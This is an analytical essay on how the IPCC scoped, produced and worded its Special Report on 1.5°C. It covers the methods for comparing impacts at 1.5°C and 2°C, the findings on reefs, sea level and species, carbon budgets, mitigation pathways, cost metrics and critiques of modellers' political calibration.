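The IPCC begins each report with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for governments to approve. It held the meeting for the Special Report in Geneva from 15 to 18 August 2016. According to Pearce's *Scientists on priorities for IPCC's special report on 1.5C*, 85 nominated experts took part. They worked from a 15-page paper by the meeting's steering committee, which had first sent a questionnaire to governments and observer organisations. The paper, *Scoping Meeting Background Document* (Krug, 2016), listed dozens of questions and warned that the report might not answer all of them and that some might have no literature to assess.

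Many of the questions were scientific and had no settled answer. How large was the carbon budget for 1.5°C? Would a temporary overshoot push ice sheets or ecosystems past thresholds beyond which they could not recover? How much carbon dioxide could people remove from the air, and how would that affect food supplies? Krug also asked whether the average global temperature was an adequate measure of the state of the climate, since sea level and ocean acidity also matter and do not change in step with it.

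One question was whether the impacts of 1.5°C of warming could be distinguished from those of 2°C. To estimate impacts, researchers start with a range of possible emissions, calculate a range of climates for each, and then estimate a range of effects on crops or coasts. The uncertainty grows at every step, and Krug warned that the final ranges for 1.5°C and 2°C might be hard to tell apart. If so, governments would have learned little from the report about the half degree they had argued over.

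The experts also had to decide what to compare 1.5°C with. Krug suggested present conditions, a future without new climate policies, or a 2°C world. The choice affects whether 1.5°C looks like a disaster or a goal worth pursuing. For example, 1.5°C means losing most of the coral reefs that remain today, but saving some that would be lost at 2°C.

A few of the questions went beyond what science can answer. Krug asked where adaptation and emission cuts could reduce risks to "socially acceptable levels", and what balance between the two would be "optimal". Researchers can survey what people in different countries consider acceptable, as the paper proposed, but choosing among the answers is a value judgement that the IPCC leaves to governments.

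Krug never asked in the paper whether governments should have chosen 1.5°C. The paper refers to the report's "singular focus" on that figure and asks how authors could best assess and communicate "the benefits of achieving this target", which assumes that there would be benefits. Krug also asked about possible drawbacks, including the side effects of large bioenergy plantations, and about the ethical implications of both meeting and missing the limit. An author could have used the answers to argue against 1.5°C, but nobody had asked authors to judge whether the limit was right.

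### The outline that governments approved in Bangkok

Governments approved the outline in Bangkok in October 2016. Their decision, the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C* (2016), provides for five chapters and at most 225 pages. It gives 60 pages to the chapter on impacts, 50 to ways of responding to climate change and 40 to emission pathways. The opening chapter gets 15 pages and the last, on sustainable development, poverty and inequality, gets 20. Governments described the topics listed under each chapter as "indicative", which gave authors some freedom, and told them to identify gaps in the science explicitly.

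Governments had asked only about 1.5°C in the Paris invitation, but in this outline they requested a comparison with 2°C, the other temperature they had written into the treaty. They asked for the impacts chapter to assess "avoided impacts and reduced risks at 1.5°C compared with 2°C", and to include higher levels of warming where the literature justified it. They also asked for a similar comparison of emission pathways, and specified that the report should be seen in the context of paragraph 17, the one with the missing emissions figure.

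They approved an outline that does not mention "acceptable" risks or an "optimal" balance. It also omits "loss and damage", the islands' term for harm that adaptation cannot prevent, although Krug had raised it in the scoping paper. It does include "response measures", which in climate negotiations means climate policies and their side effects on other economies, including those of oil exporters. Authors could still discuss loss and damage under "limits to adaptive capacity", but without the name that gave the issue its political force.

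The timetable was short. The IPCC planned to select authors by the end of January 2017, hold the first of four author meetings that March, and have governments approve the finished report in September 2018. The International Science Council, which interviewed several of the IPCC's leading scientists before the report was published, called the workload unprecedented.

### How the request produced its own literature

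The inclusion of 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement surprised most climate scientists, according to Provost. Petteri Taalas, head of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent agencies, told the panel's bureau in 2016 that past and committed emissions had already put the world beyond such a target. Some scientists found the subject uninteresting because the world had already warmed by about 1°C and another half a degree left little to study. Others feared the work would waste time and money on a limit the world was bound to miss.

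Many also objected on ethical grounds, thinking that scientists would mislead the public about how much warming was still avoidable if they treated 1.5°C as a plausible outcome. This concern is serious because people may take a published pathway to 1.5°C as evidence that the world can follow it, even if it depends on technology that barely exists. But if scientists had refused the request, governments would have kept the limit in the treaty and gone on citing it without knowing what it required. Scientists who accepted the invitation could still report that the limit was out of reach.

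*Climate Science for Policy?* (Livingston, 2018) traces how these attitudes changed. During the Structured Expert Dialogue, many IPCC authors considered 1.5°C a distraction from the discussion of 2°C but did not tell government delegates so. After Paris, they were surprised, and then accepted that the subject needed research. Many Special Report authors came to see the earlier scepticism as an embarrassing sign of how little they had engaged with the politics.

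Livingston and Rummukainen (2020) studied the same change in *Taking science by surprise*, using official documents and interviews with Special Report authors. They describe 1.5°C as a "boundary object", something two communities can share while each uses it for its own purposes. Negotiators used it as a symbol of ambition, and researchers as a quantity they could put into a model. They argue that the number acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation.

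The documents support this account of where the number came from. The interviews are weaker evidence of how scientists in general changed their minds, because anyone who still thought the report pointless was unlikely to have agreed to write it. The interviewers also planned to ask a leading question, "How did it become more than unrealistic goal?", which implies that the goal was once unrealistic and no longer was.

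Researchers published few papers on 1.5°C before 2015, about 25 in 2017 and about 215 in 2018, according to Provost, who cites an earlier draft of the study by Livingston and Rummukainen. Scientists wanted the IPCC to assess their work and knew the deadlines. Krug announced in the scoping paper that they would have to submit papers by October 2017 for the second draft and have them accepted by April 2018 for the final one. The panel later moved the final cut-off to 15 May.

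Researchers had about a year between the Bangkok outline and the deadline for submitting papers. A modelling team with its software already running could produce new results in that time, but a team that first had to find funding and then study several seasons of harvests or fishing would have struggled. The timetable probably favoured large modelling groups, most of them in rich countries, and made it harder to fill the gap in research from the most vulnerable places.

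The finished report cites more than 6,000 references. If the count of papers on 1.5°C is even roughly right, most of those references were not studies of that limit. The IPCC had to infer what would happen at 1.5°C from research on other levels of warming and on subjects such as energy, farming and poverty.

Provost defends this way of working, arguing that politics may influence the questions the IPCC asks as long as it does not influence the answers. This rule is sound for judging a single finding but less helpful for judging a whole body of research, because governments' questions help determine which evidence exists. Before Paris, the islands had struggled to argue for 1.5°C because so few scientists had studied it. By 2018 they could cite hundreds of papers, but no government had invited the IPCC to report on the limit they had originally asked for, "well below 1.5°C".

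## How the report compared impacts at 1.5°C and 2°C

While planning the Special Report, Krug had warned that the impacts of 1.5°C and 2°C might be too similar to tell apart. Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019), who wrote the chapter on impacts, found that this was true of only some impacts. Climate models show large and widespread differences in extreme temperatures between the two levels, but differences in drought and heavy rain only in certain regions. The authors found no evidence that the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north, would weaken more at 2°C than at 1.5°C, and no robust study of how either level would affect Antarctic sea ice.

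The report called a difference "robust" if at least two-thirds of the models agreed on its direction at a given place and it was statistically significant across large regions. A difference can meet both criteria even when the models disagree about its size.

### How researchers isolate half a degree

Climate modellers usually feed a scenario of future greenhouse gas emissions into a model and see how much the planet warms. Governments had instead asked about a temperature, and Mitchell, AchutaRao and colleagues (2017), in *Half a degree additional warming, prognosis and projected impacts (HAPPI)*, explain why the standard scenarios suited that question poorly. In RCP2.6, the lowest scenario that modelling groups then shared, the world was likely to end the century between 0.3°C and 1.7°C warmer than in 1986–2005, depending on the model. Both 1.5°C and 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures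 fall within that range. If researchers simply compared two scenarios, the results would therefore reflect disagreements between models as much as the effect of half a degree.

Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues relied mainly on time sampling, which uses existing model runs. A researcher takes a run in which the world keeps warming, finds the 20 years or so around the moment when it reaches 1.5°C, and records the rainfall or the hottest days in that period. The researcher then does the same for 2°C and repeats the process with other models. A model that warms quickly reaches both levels sooner, but this does not distort the comparison much, because the researcher compares the two periods within each model.

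The method has two weaknesses, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Models reach 1.5°C at very different dates, and other influences on the climate change between those dates. If one model reaches it in 2030 and another in 2050, the ozone hole will have recovered further in the second, which affects winds in the Southern Hemisphere. Each run also spends too few years near a given temperature to show how often a rare flood or heatwave would occur.

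The HAPPI project designed its experiments to avoid both problems. Modellers simulate the decade 2006–2015, a similar decade in a world 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and another in a world 2°C warmer. They run each decade 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting weather, which gives them 500 to 1,000 years of weather for each world. They simulate only the atmosphere so that they can do this many runs. They supply the sea surface temperatures by adding the average warming from other models to the temperatures that ships, buoys and satellites recorded in 2006–2015.

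The project used RCP2.6 for the 1.5°C world because the models' average warming in that scenario was 1.55°C. No standard scenario led to 2°C, so Mitchell and colleagues blended 41% RCP2.6 with 59% of the next scenario up to get 2.05°C. They kept air pollution, ozone and land use the same in both worlds. This isolates the effect of the extra warming but makes the worlds somewhat artificial, since a society that let warming reach 2°C would probably also have different farmland and air quality. The ocean in these experiments cannot react to the atmosphere, and every run repeats the El Niño and La Niña events of the same decade. The runs last ten years, which is too short to capture slow changes such as the melting of ice sheets.

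Pattern scaling requires less computing. Researchers work out how much a local climate changes for each degree of global warming, then multiply that by the amount of global warming being studied. If the hottest days in a region warm by 2°C for each degree of global warming, another half a degree of global warming makes them 1°C hotter. The method works badly where local changes are not proportional to global warming.

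The report also relied on interpolation, for example to estimate how much land would change from one type of ecosystem to another, such as from forest to savannah. In the summary, Allen and colleagues put this at about 4% of land at 1°C of warming and 13% at 2°C, and infer that the area at risk would be roughly 50% lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C. Linear interpolation would give 8.5% at 1.5°C, which is only about a third lower than at 2°C. The 50% figure therefore depends on the plausible but additional assumption that the affected area grows faster as the world warms.

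Researchers can also study the effects of the last half a degree of warming. The world was about that much warmer in 1991–2010 than in 1960–1979, and a 2017 study by Schleussner and colleagues, cited by Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, found significant changes in extreme weather between the two periods. This is the most direct evidence that half a degree matters, because it comes from measurements. But the next half a degree could do more damage than the last if it pushes a natural system past a threshold. Sea level and ice also respond so slowly that the record does not yet show the full effect of past warming.

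All these methods describe only the climate. To estimate the effect on harvests or wildlife, researchers correct the climate model's known errors, translate its output to a local scale and feed it into a separate model of crops, rivers or species. For crops, most of the uncertainty comes from differences between crop models.

### Passing through a temperature and settling at it

Most of the evidence in the chapter comes from simulations in which the world passes through 1.5°C or 2°C on its way to higher temperatures. This hardly matters for extremes of heat and rainfall, because models give very similar results whether temperatures are still rising or have levelled off. It matters somewhat more for average rainfall, and a great deal for sea level.

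Oceans and ice take centuries or longer to adjust to a new temperature. Marzeion and colleagues estimated that melting glaciers would raise sea level by 54–97 mm by 2100 at 1.5°C and by 63–112 mm at 2°C. The ranges are close because glaciers will spend much of this century responding to warming that has already happened. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues expect that sea level would eventually be very different at 1.5°C and 2°C if those temperatures lasted for thousands of years. They had few simulations of such long periods, but a comparison that stops at 2100 leaves out much of the risk to coastal countries.

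A policy that aimed for 1.5°C could have worse impacts than those the Special Report lists for that temperature, because warming could go higher. The report's emission pathways typically leave a one-third chance of exceeding the limit they aim for. Most of the 1.5°C pathways also involve an overshoot lasting decades, during which people and ecosystems would face the effects of the higher temperature. Arctic sea ice would grow back within decades of the world cooling again, but coral reefs would suffer severe damage even from a short overshoot.

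### The main findings

The table shows the main findings on impacts from the summary governments approved in October 2018, with the confidence levels Allen and colleagues gave them.

| Impact | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | Further decline of 70–90% | Decline of more than 99% | High for 1.5°C, very high for 2°C |
| Ice-free summers in the Arctic Ocean | One per century | At least one per decade | High |
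| Rise in average sea level by 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more | Medium |
| Species that lose over half of the area with a suitable climate | 6% of insects, 8% of plants, 4% of vertebrates | 18% of insects, 16% of plants, 8% of vertebrates | Medium |
| Extremely hot days in mid-latitudes | Up to about 3°C hotter | Up to about 4°C hotter | High |
| Share of people facing greater water stress because of climate change | Up to 50% smaller than at 2°C | No separate figure | Medium |
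| People both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty, by 2050 | Up to several hundred million fewer than at 2°C | No separate figure | Medium |

These figures date from 2018, before the IPCC revised its estimate of past warming.

Some confidence levels differ between the summary and the underlying chapter. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues had very high confidence in the loss of 70–90% of reefs at 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that ice-free Arctic summers would be substantially more likely at 2°C. Both findings have high confidence in the summary.

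Corals die when the water stays too warm for too long. They depend on algae that live in their tissue, and 4–6 weeks at 1°C above the usual summer maximum can make them expel the algae and turn white, a process called bleaching. In 2016–2018, large reef systems such as Australia's Great Barrier Reef lost as much as half of their shallow-water corals. An estimated 10–30% of today's reefs might survive at 1.5°C and almost none at 2°C, which makes a strong case for the lower limit even though the estimate for 1.5°C may be too optimistic. Some of the models behind it assume that corals can adapt to 0.2–1°C of warming per decade, which nobody has observed. One study assumes that reefs recover from mass die-offs in five years, when they usually need more than 15.

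The Arctic figures are less precise than they look. "Ice-free" means less than 1 million square kilometres of ice, so some ice could remain. Most climate models simulate slower ice loss than has been observed. Researchers use observations to correct for this, and the results depend heavily on how they do it. For any single year after warming has stabilised at 2°C, Sigmond and colleagues put the chance of an ice-free summer at 19%, while Niederdrenk and Notz got estimates from 10% to more than 99%, depending on which observations they used. The studies agree much more closely that the chance is higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

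Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues estimated with medium confidence that about 420 million fewer people would frequently face extreme heatwaves at 1.5°C than at 2°C, assuming people's vulnerability stays the same.

The findings on water and poverty depend on how societies develop as well as on the climate. The chapter includes estimates by Byers and colleagues of how many people in 2050 would be vulnerable to poverty and face at least two kinds of climate risk, such as water shortage and failing crops. With moderate economic development, they expect 203 million such people at 1.5°C and 562 million at 2°C, a difference that fits the summary's "several hundred million". But they expect only 117 million at 2°C in a world with little poverty and inequality, and 487 million at 1.5°C in a very unequal one. By these estimates, reducing poverty could protect more people than avoiding the extra half a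 degree, although governments can pursue both. The summary mentions that risks depend on development, but its poverty figure doesn't show how much.

### Sea level: a difference without a reliable total

Allen and colleagues write that up to 10 million fewer people would face risks from rising seas in 2100 if the sea rose 0.1 metres less. They do not say how many people would face those risks at 1.5°C or at 2°C. When delegates discussed the sentence in Incheon, an author explained that the team could not robustly estimate either total but could estimate the difference between them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. India's delegate replied that this would be hard to explain to policymakers.

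In the studies that Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues compiled, Nicholls and colleagues expected the sea to rise by 24–54 cm by 2100 at 1.5°C and by 31–65 cm at 2°C. Sanderson and colleagues expected 50–80 cm and 60–90 cm respectively. The two teams disagree by about 25 cm on the total rise, but both find that the extra half a degree adds roughly 10 cm. Each team makes the same assumptions for both temperatures, so an error about the Antarctic ice sheet, for example, raises or lowers both estimates and largely cancels out in the difference between them. It would not cancel out if the ice sheet became unstable between 1.5°C and 2°C, which Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues consider possible. The difference would then eventually be much larger than 10 cm.

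The chapter gives ranges of 31–69 million people exposed to flooding in 2100 at 1.5°C and 32–79 million at 2°C. These ranges largely overlap. The figure of 10 million matches the difference between their upper ends, but their lower ends differ by only about 1 million, so the words "up to" are important. Both ranges use the world's population in 2010 and assume that nobody builds defences or moves away. Because people will do both, the ranges show how many people live in areas at risk, not how many the sea will flood.

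The figure also stops at 2100. Egypt's delegate objected that it ignored a possible sea level rise of several metres, which could put hundreds of millions of people at risk, and a co-chair replied that the next paragraph of the summary dealt with this. Nicholls and colleagues estimated that, even without such a rise, the number of people at risk of flooding each year would grow from 63 million in 2100 to 138 million in 2300 if the world settled at 1.5°C and nobody improved today's coastal defences.

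A global count also doesn't show the effects on small islands, and studies disagreed on how much these islands would gain from the lower limit. Rasmussen and colleagues found that staying at 1.5°C would roughly halve the increase in extreme floods in the eastern United States and Europe, but would help small islands less. Vitousek and colleagues found that tropical islands are particularly sensitive to sea level rise, and that 10–20 cm could double how often they flood. If the second study is right, the extra 10 cm of sea level rise at 2°C would affect these islands more than almost anywhere else.

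### Species: percentages from one study

The species percentages in the table come from a 2018 study by Rachel Warren, a lead author of the impacts chapter, and her colleagues. They examined 105,501 species, of which 73,224 were plants, 19,848 insects and 12,429 vertebrates. For each species, they worked out which climates it can live in, mapped where those climates would be at each level of warming, and allowed for its ability to move. They counted how many species would lose more than half of their range.

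At 2°C, 18% of the insects in the study, or about 3,600 species, would lose over half their range. At 1.5°C, 6% would, or about 1,200 species. The uncertainty is wide, at 6–35% for 2°C and 1–18% for 1.5°C, and Allen and colleagues left these intervals out of the summary. The results also depend on whether species can reach their new habitat. If roads, farms or mountains block the way, the share at 1.5°C rises from 6% to 10%.

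A species can lose half of its range without going extinct. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues found no research that directly estimates how many species would be at risk of extinction worldwide at either temperature. They inferred that fewer would be at risk at 1.5°C than at 2°C, because fewer would lose nearly all of their range. The study also leaves out extreme weather and the way species depend on each other, so it would miss the harm to a plant that keeps a suitable climate but loses its pollinator.

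In Incheon, Saudi Arabia and India questioned the paragraph's medium confidence level, and Saudi Arabia wanted the text to acknowledge that the numbers came from one study. After a long discussion, delegates agreed on a footnote stating that the numbers are illustrative, consistent with earlier studies and "adopted from one recent meta-study". "Meta-study" is misleading, because it normally means an analysis that pools other studies' results, whereas Warren and colleagues ran their own simulations. Still, the footnote gives readers the information they need most. Other research, including a separate study of plants, supports the direction of the finding, but the exact percentages depend on one team's methods.

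The summary also says that the world's annual fisheries catch would fall by about 1.5 million tonnes at 1.5°C and by more than 3 million tonnes at 2°C. After a question from the United States, delegates added that these figures come from "one global fishery model".

### The reasons for concern

The Special Report on 1.5°C sums up the risks in an updated version of the "burning embers" chart from earlier assessments. White means no detectable effect from climate change, yellow moderate risk, red high risk and purple very high risk. For four of the five reasons for concern, the chart places high or very high risk at lower temperatures than the IPCC's previous assessment did in 2014. Risk to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, becomes very high between 1.5°C and 2°C, down from 2.6°C. Risk from the uneven distribution of impacts becomes high between 1.5°C and 2°C, down from 1.6–2.6°C,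 and risk from the total global size of impacts becomes high between 1.5°C and 2.5°C, down from 3.6°C. For large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the threshold for high risk fell from around 4°C to 2.5°C. The assessment of extreme weather barely changed, with risk becoming high between 1°C and 1.5°C, but was made with more confidence.

These changes reflect new evidence and new judgements about it. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues define high risk as "severe and widespread" impacts, and very high risk as severe impacts that are hard to reverse or adapt to. They do not always set the boundary between the two at the same temperature. In one passage they write that the risk to coral reefs becomes very high by 1.2°C, and in another that it does so at 1.5°C. By the first account, reefs would already be in the worst category well before warming reached 1.5°C.

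### How the wording avoids a recommendation

Allen and colleagues wrote most of their findings on impacts as comparisons. Risks are higher at 1.5°C than today, "but lower than at 2°C". Impacts on wildlife are also lower at 1.5°C, and the sea rises less. Someone willing to accept 2°C of warming in exchange for cheap energy could agree with all of these statements.

Small changes of wording can affect this balance. In Incheon, Haiti and several other Caribbean countries objected to a sentence about the "benefits" of 1.5°C for ecosystems, because policymakers might conclude that this much warming was good. The authors rewrote it to say that impacts would be lower. Both versions describe the same difference, but calling it a benefit makes 2°C the baseline and 1.5°C an improvement. The authors had used the word freely in the chapter, and the IPCC used it again in its press release, which said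 that limiting warming to 1.5°C has "clear benefits to people and natural ecosystems".

Even a careful comparison requires choices about which impacts to include. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their risk charts show only a selection, which may leave out some impacts of particular interest to decision-makers. Their chapter also mentions gains from warming, such as lower heating demand in much of Europe, a longer shipping season in the Arctic and an extra €0.5 billion a year for British tourism at 2°C. The summary's section on impacts includes none of these gains. That is reasonable in a short document, since they are small beside the harms. Southern Europe, for example, could lose up to €6 billion a year in tourism at the same temperature. Some possible harms are missing too, because nobody had studied them. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues found no research comparing how 1.5°C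 and 2°C would affect migration, for instance.

The estimated difference between impacts at 1.5°C and 2°C depends heavily on how they are measured. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would spare 420 million people frequent extreme heatwaves, but under the broader definition that Byers and colleagues use, the number of people exposed to heatwaves rises from about 4 billion at 1.5°C to 6 billion at 2°C. According to the summary, the lower limit could reduce the share of people facing increased water stress by up to 50%. Byers and colleagues, using a different measure, find that 3.3 billion people are exposed to water stress at 1.5°C and 3.7 billion at 2°C, a difference of about 9%.

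Estimates of economic damage vary even more. In one set cited in the chapter, the loss in 2100 is 0.3% of the world's income at 1.5°C and 0.5% at 2°C. The difference can be presented as a 40% reduction in losses or as a saving of 0.2% of income. Marshall Burke and colleagues, using a statistical method, estimate that the lower limit would save 3.5% of the world's income by the end of the century. In the summary, Allen and colleagues don't choose between such figures and say only that the risks to economic growth are lower at 1.5°C. They add in a footnote that losses such as human lives and cultural heritage are hard to express in money.

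Governments chose the comparison between 1.5°C and 2°C when they approved the report's outline. Zimbabwe and Egypt later objected in Incheon that the IPCC's task was to assess 1.5°C alone. Compared with the 3.7°C of warming that one study projects by 2100 without climate policies, both limits would avoid most of the economic damage, and the difference between them looks small. The comparison with 2°C is the right one for a government deciding which of the Paris Agreement's two limits to aim for, but it makes 1.5°C look better than a comparison with the present would.

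Comparing impacts at 1.5°C and 2°C cannot show that 1.5°C is the right limit. Nearly all the risks in the report's summary increase with temperature, so a comparison of impacts will almost always favour the lower of two limits. To argue for a particular limit, a government also has to consider how hard and how expensive it would be to stay below it.

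## What the report said about reaching 1.5°C, its cost and its feasibility

In the Special Report's second chapter, *Mitigation pathways compatible with 1.5°C in the context of sustainable development*, Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues examine how the world could keep warming below 1.5°C. Their analysis relies on the fact that peak warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, and warming continues until emissions reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add.

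### The carbon budget

People had emitted about 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by the end of 2017. In the summary, Allen and colleagues put the budget remaining after that date at 580 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and at 420 billion for a two-thirds chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so at a constant rate the budgets would last:

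- 580 ÷ 42 ≈ 14 years, until late 2031
- 420 ÷ 42 = 10 years, until the end of 2027

Emissions cannot stay constant for 14 years and then stop overnight. If they fall to zero in a straight line, the world emits half as much over the same period, so each budget lasts twice as long. The larger budget would last about 28 years and the smaller 20, close to the 30 and 20 years that Rogelj and colleagues give. If emissions first stayed at 42 billion tonnes a year for ten more years, only 160 billion tonnes of the larger budget would be left, and emissions would then have to fall to zero in less than eight years.

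The budget is very uncertain. Scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and this alone could raise or lower the figure by 400 billion tonnes, so the world might have had anywhere from four to 23 years of emissions left in 2018. Cuts in methane and other pollutants could change the budget by another 250 billion tonnes, and carbon released by thawing permafrost and by wetlands could reduce it by up to 100 billion this century. Better methods had already added about 300 billion tonnes to the estimate since the IPCC's previous assessment, equal to seven years of emissions.

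The carbon budget also depends on how past warming is measured. For the budget of 580 billion tonnes, Rogelj and colleagues used air temperatures everywhere, which puts warming in 2006–2015 at 0.97°C. The opening chapter's measure puts it at 0.87°C, which raises the budget for an even chance to 770 billion tonnes. A difference of 0.1°C in the estimate of past warming therefore changes the budget by 190 billion tonnes, or four and a half years of emissions.

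### From a budget to a pathway

A carbon budget does not specify who should cut emissions or when. Researchers work this out with integrated assessment models, which represent the energy system, land use and the economy together. A modeller sets the limit and makes assumptions about population, technology and demand. The model then calculates the cheapest way to meet the limit, typically by raising a price on carbon until emissions fall far enough.

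Rogelj and colleagues collected pathways from many such studies, ran the emissions through a simple climate model and sorted the pathways by the resulting temperature. The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, the online edition of the Special Report, defines a 1.5°C pathway as one with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, or of returning it to that level by around 2100. Very few of the pathways stayed below 1.5°C for the whole century.

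The table gives the main results from the final published summary. Unless noted otherwise, the 1.5°C column covers pathways with no or limited overshoot (less than 0.1°C), and the 2°C column covers pathways with a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C. Bracketed ranges in the first two rows cover the middle half of the pathways.

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% (40–60%) | About 25% (10–30%) |
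| Net-zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 (2045–2055) | Around 2070 (2065–2080) |
| Cut in industrial carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, from 2010 | 65–90% | 50–80% |
| Low-emission share of transport energy in 2050 | 35–65% | 25–45% |
| Carbon dioxide removal this century | 100–1,000 billion tonnes | No separate figure |
| Energy investment | About 12% more than for 2°C (mostly from pathways with a larger overshoot) | Baseline for comparison |
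| Marginal abatement cost | 3–4 times the cost for 2°C | Baseline for comparison |

Some accounts of the Special Report give other figures for 2°C because the summary changed after governments approved it. In the version the IPCC approved on 6 October 2018, emissions in the 2°C pathways fell by about 20% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2075. The final figures narrowed the gap between the 1.5°C and 2°C pathways from 25 to 20 percentage points for emissions cuts by 2030, and from 25 to 20 years for the net-zero date.

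Rogelj and colleagues also supplied the emissions figure that governments had left out of paragraph 17 of the Paris decision. In half of the pathways with no or limited overshoot, the world emits greenhouse gases equivalent to 25–30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. Countries' pledges at the time would have led to 52–58 billion tonnes, about twice as much, and were consistent with roughly 3°C of warming by 2100.

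The IPCC used four example pathways, labelled P1 to P4, to show how much routes to the same temperature can differ. In P1, people use 32% less energy in 2050 than in 2010 while living standards rise, and they remove carbon dioxide only by planting forests. In P4, energy use grows by 44%, and carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 are still 4% higher than in 2010. Temperatures go well past 1.5°C and then have to come down again. To lower them, people grow energy crops on about 7.2 million square kilometres in 2050, nearly the area of Australia. They burn the crops for energy, then capture the carbon dioxide and bury it, a method called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. By 2100 they have buried 1,191 billion tonnes this way, equal to 28 years of emissions at the 2018 rate.

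### What the cost figures measure

The marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of avoiding the last and most expensive tonne of emissions, can rise much faster than the total cost. Suppose a country avoids nine tonnes at $20 each, then has to avoid a tenth at $80 to meet a stricter limit. Its marginal cost quadruples, but its total cost rises by only 44%, from $180 to $260. The finding that marginal costs are 3–4 times higher for 1.5°C therefore does not mean that meeting the limit would cost 3–4 times as much.

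The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that modellers obtain these costs by working backwards. They estimate how low emissions must be by a certain date, then find a carbon price that would reduce emissions to that level. The result depends on assumptions about three decades of technology, economic growth and policy, which nobody can predict accurately.

It also depends on how much weight modellers give to later costs. The IPCC's *Global price of carbon emissions consistent with mitigation pathways*, the chart behind the comparison, shows average carbon prices for 2030–2100 discounted at 5% a year. Discounting gives a cost less weight the later it occurs. At 5%, a cost of $100 in 2100 counts as about $2 in 2020.

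Allen and colleagues estimate that in 1.5°C pathways the world would invest about $830 billion a year more in energy between 2016 and 2050 than under existing policies. Estimates from the six models behind this average range from $150 billion to $1.7 trillion. In four of the six pathways, warming overshoots 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, so the average may understate the investment needed to avoid an overshoot. The summary also puts total energy investment, including money the world would have spent anyway, at $2.4 trillion a year from 2016 to 2035, or about 2.5% of the world's income.

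None of these figures is the total cost of meeting the limit. Allen and colleagues explain that few studies had estimated that cost for 1.5°C and that the Special Report did not assess them. The report therefore gives no estimate of how much poorer a country would be for choosing 1.5°C over 2°C.

### Feasibility without a verdict

The authors wrote that there was "no single answer" to whether the world could still limit warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC defined feasibility as the capacity of a whole system to achieve a particular outcome, and the authors examined six dimensions of it: geophysical, environmental and ecological, technological, economic, socio-cultural, and institutional.

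The physical evidence was fairly encouraging because past emissions alone were unlikely to take warming to 1.5°C. Whether warming reached that level depended on future emissions. Allen and colleagues noted that solar power, wind power and electricity storage had become substantially more feasible within a few years. Some industries and countries had changed as fast as the 1.5°C pathways required, but change that fast had never happened on a global scale.

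Land was a harder constraint. At the upper end of the pathways, bioenergy with carbon capture removes 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, but the report's upper estimate of what was achievable was 5 billion. Forests and other uses of land remove up to 11 billion tonnes a year, but the report's upper estimate for new forests was 3.6 billion. Some pathways therefore meet the temperature limit by removing more carbon dioxide than these estimates allow.

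Institutions could also be an obstacle. Most modelling studies could not produce a 1.5°C pathway for a world with persistent poverty, inequality and weak international cooperation.

The IPCC reasonably declined to give a yes or no answer on whether limiting warming to 1.5°C was feasible, because the outcome depends on choices that governments have yet to make. Voters' dislike of a carbon tax today does not make a pathway impossible in the way that breaking a law of nature would. But the six dimensions of feasibility do not add up to a probability, and an official could cite the encouraging ones and ignore the rest.

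The report was more definite about particular courses of action. It concluded with high confidence that if countries did no more than they had pledged for 2030, even very challenging cuts afterwards would not limit warming to 1.5°C. Meeting the limit would then require both net zero emissions less than 15 years after 2030 and a climate less sensitive than expected. This nearly ruled out 1.5°C, but only under pledges that governments could still change.

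### Whether modellers made the limit look achievable

In 2014, IPCC experts had told delegates that there was very little research on 1.5°C. Four years later, Rogelj and colleagues had a collection of pathways to it. *Navigating the political* (van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) examined how this happened and concluded that modellers and policymakers had given each other legitimacy. Governments' interest in 1.5°C gave modellers a reason to search for pathways, and the published pathways then made the limit more credible as a goal. The paper calls this continual adjustment between the two groups "political calibration".

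In their view, 1.5°C came to look achievable largely because modellers allowed an overshoot and large removals of carbon dioxide later in the century. Suppose, for example, that the remaining budget is 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and a model cannot cut emissions fast enough to stay within it. The limit is then out of reach. But if the modeller allows emissions of 800 billion tonnes and the removal of 380 billion after 2050, the net total by 2100 is 420 billion. This makes the limit achievable in the model, though people have to live through the overshoot and someone later has to carry out the removal.

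Discounting makes it attractive to remove carbon dioxide later. At 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 2080 counts as a cost of about $11 in 2020. A model that minimises discounted cost over a century will tend to select that removal over a cut that costs $50 in 2020, even though the removal may never happen.

van Beek and colleagues describe the dilemmas this created for modellers. They had to serve a policy process that wanted pathways to 1.5°C, whatever they privately thought of their realism. They could widen the range of options they modelled, but some options were politically sensitive. They also wanted to tell a clear story without prescribing a policy. Van Beek and colleagues conclude that the political neutrality of these models is in doubt. One of the paper's authors, Detlef van Vuuren, is a leading modeller, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

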